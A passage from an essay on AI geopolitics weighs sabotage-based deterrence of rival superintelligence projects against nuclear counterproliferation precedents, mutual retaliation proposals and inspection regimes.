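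The approach needs no treaty, inspectorate or consent, but it needs good intelligence, because without it a government could miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. The two sides would also have to agree, at least roughly, on what would provoke an attack. Progress towards superintelligence is gradual and hard to see from outside, unlike a nuclear explosion, which is unmistakable.

The Cold War doctrine deterred countries from using weapons they already had. Efforts to stop a rival from building something are more like Israel's attacks on reactors in Iraq and Syria and the strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026. Syria is not known to have rebuilt its reactor, but Iraq moved to secret enrichment after 1981, and Iran shut inspectors out of the bombed plants. An AI developer under the same threat could bury its data centres or spread its chips among many sites. It could also keep copies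 of its weights elsewhere, so that destroying the chips would only delay it.

Seth Baum and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, suggest that rival AI powers might coexist if each promised to retaliate for an attack on its essential AI systems. These threats would protect data centres, whereas peace under Hendrycks's plan depends on data centres being vulnerable. A government that announced both policies would have to explain why its own data centres should be exempt from attack.

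Inspection and sabotage could support each other in principle. Inspectors might reassure a nervous government that its rival had no forbidden project, which would remove a reason to attack. But they would also need to know where the chips were, and a country that expected sabotage would have the same reason to withhold those locations as Iran has to withhold the location of its uranium.
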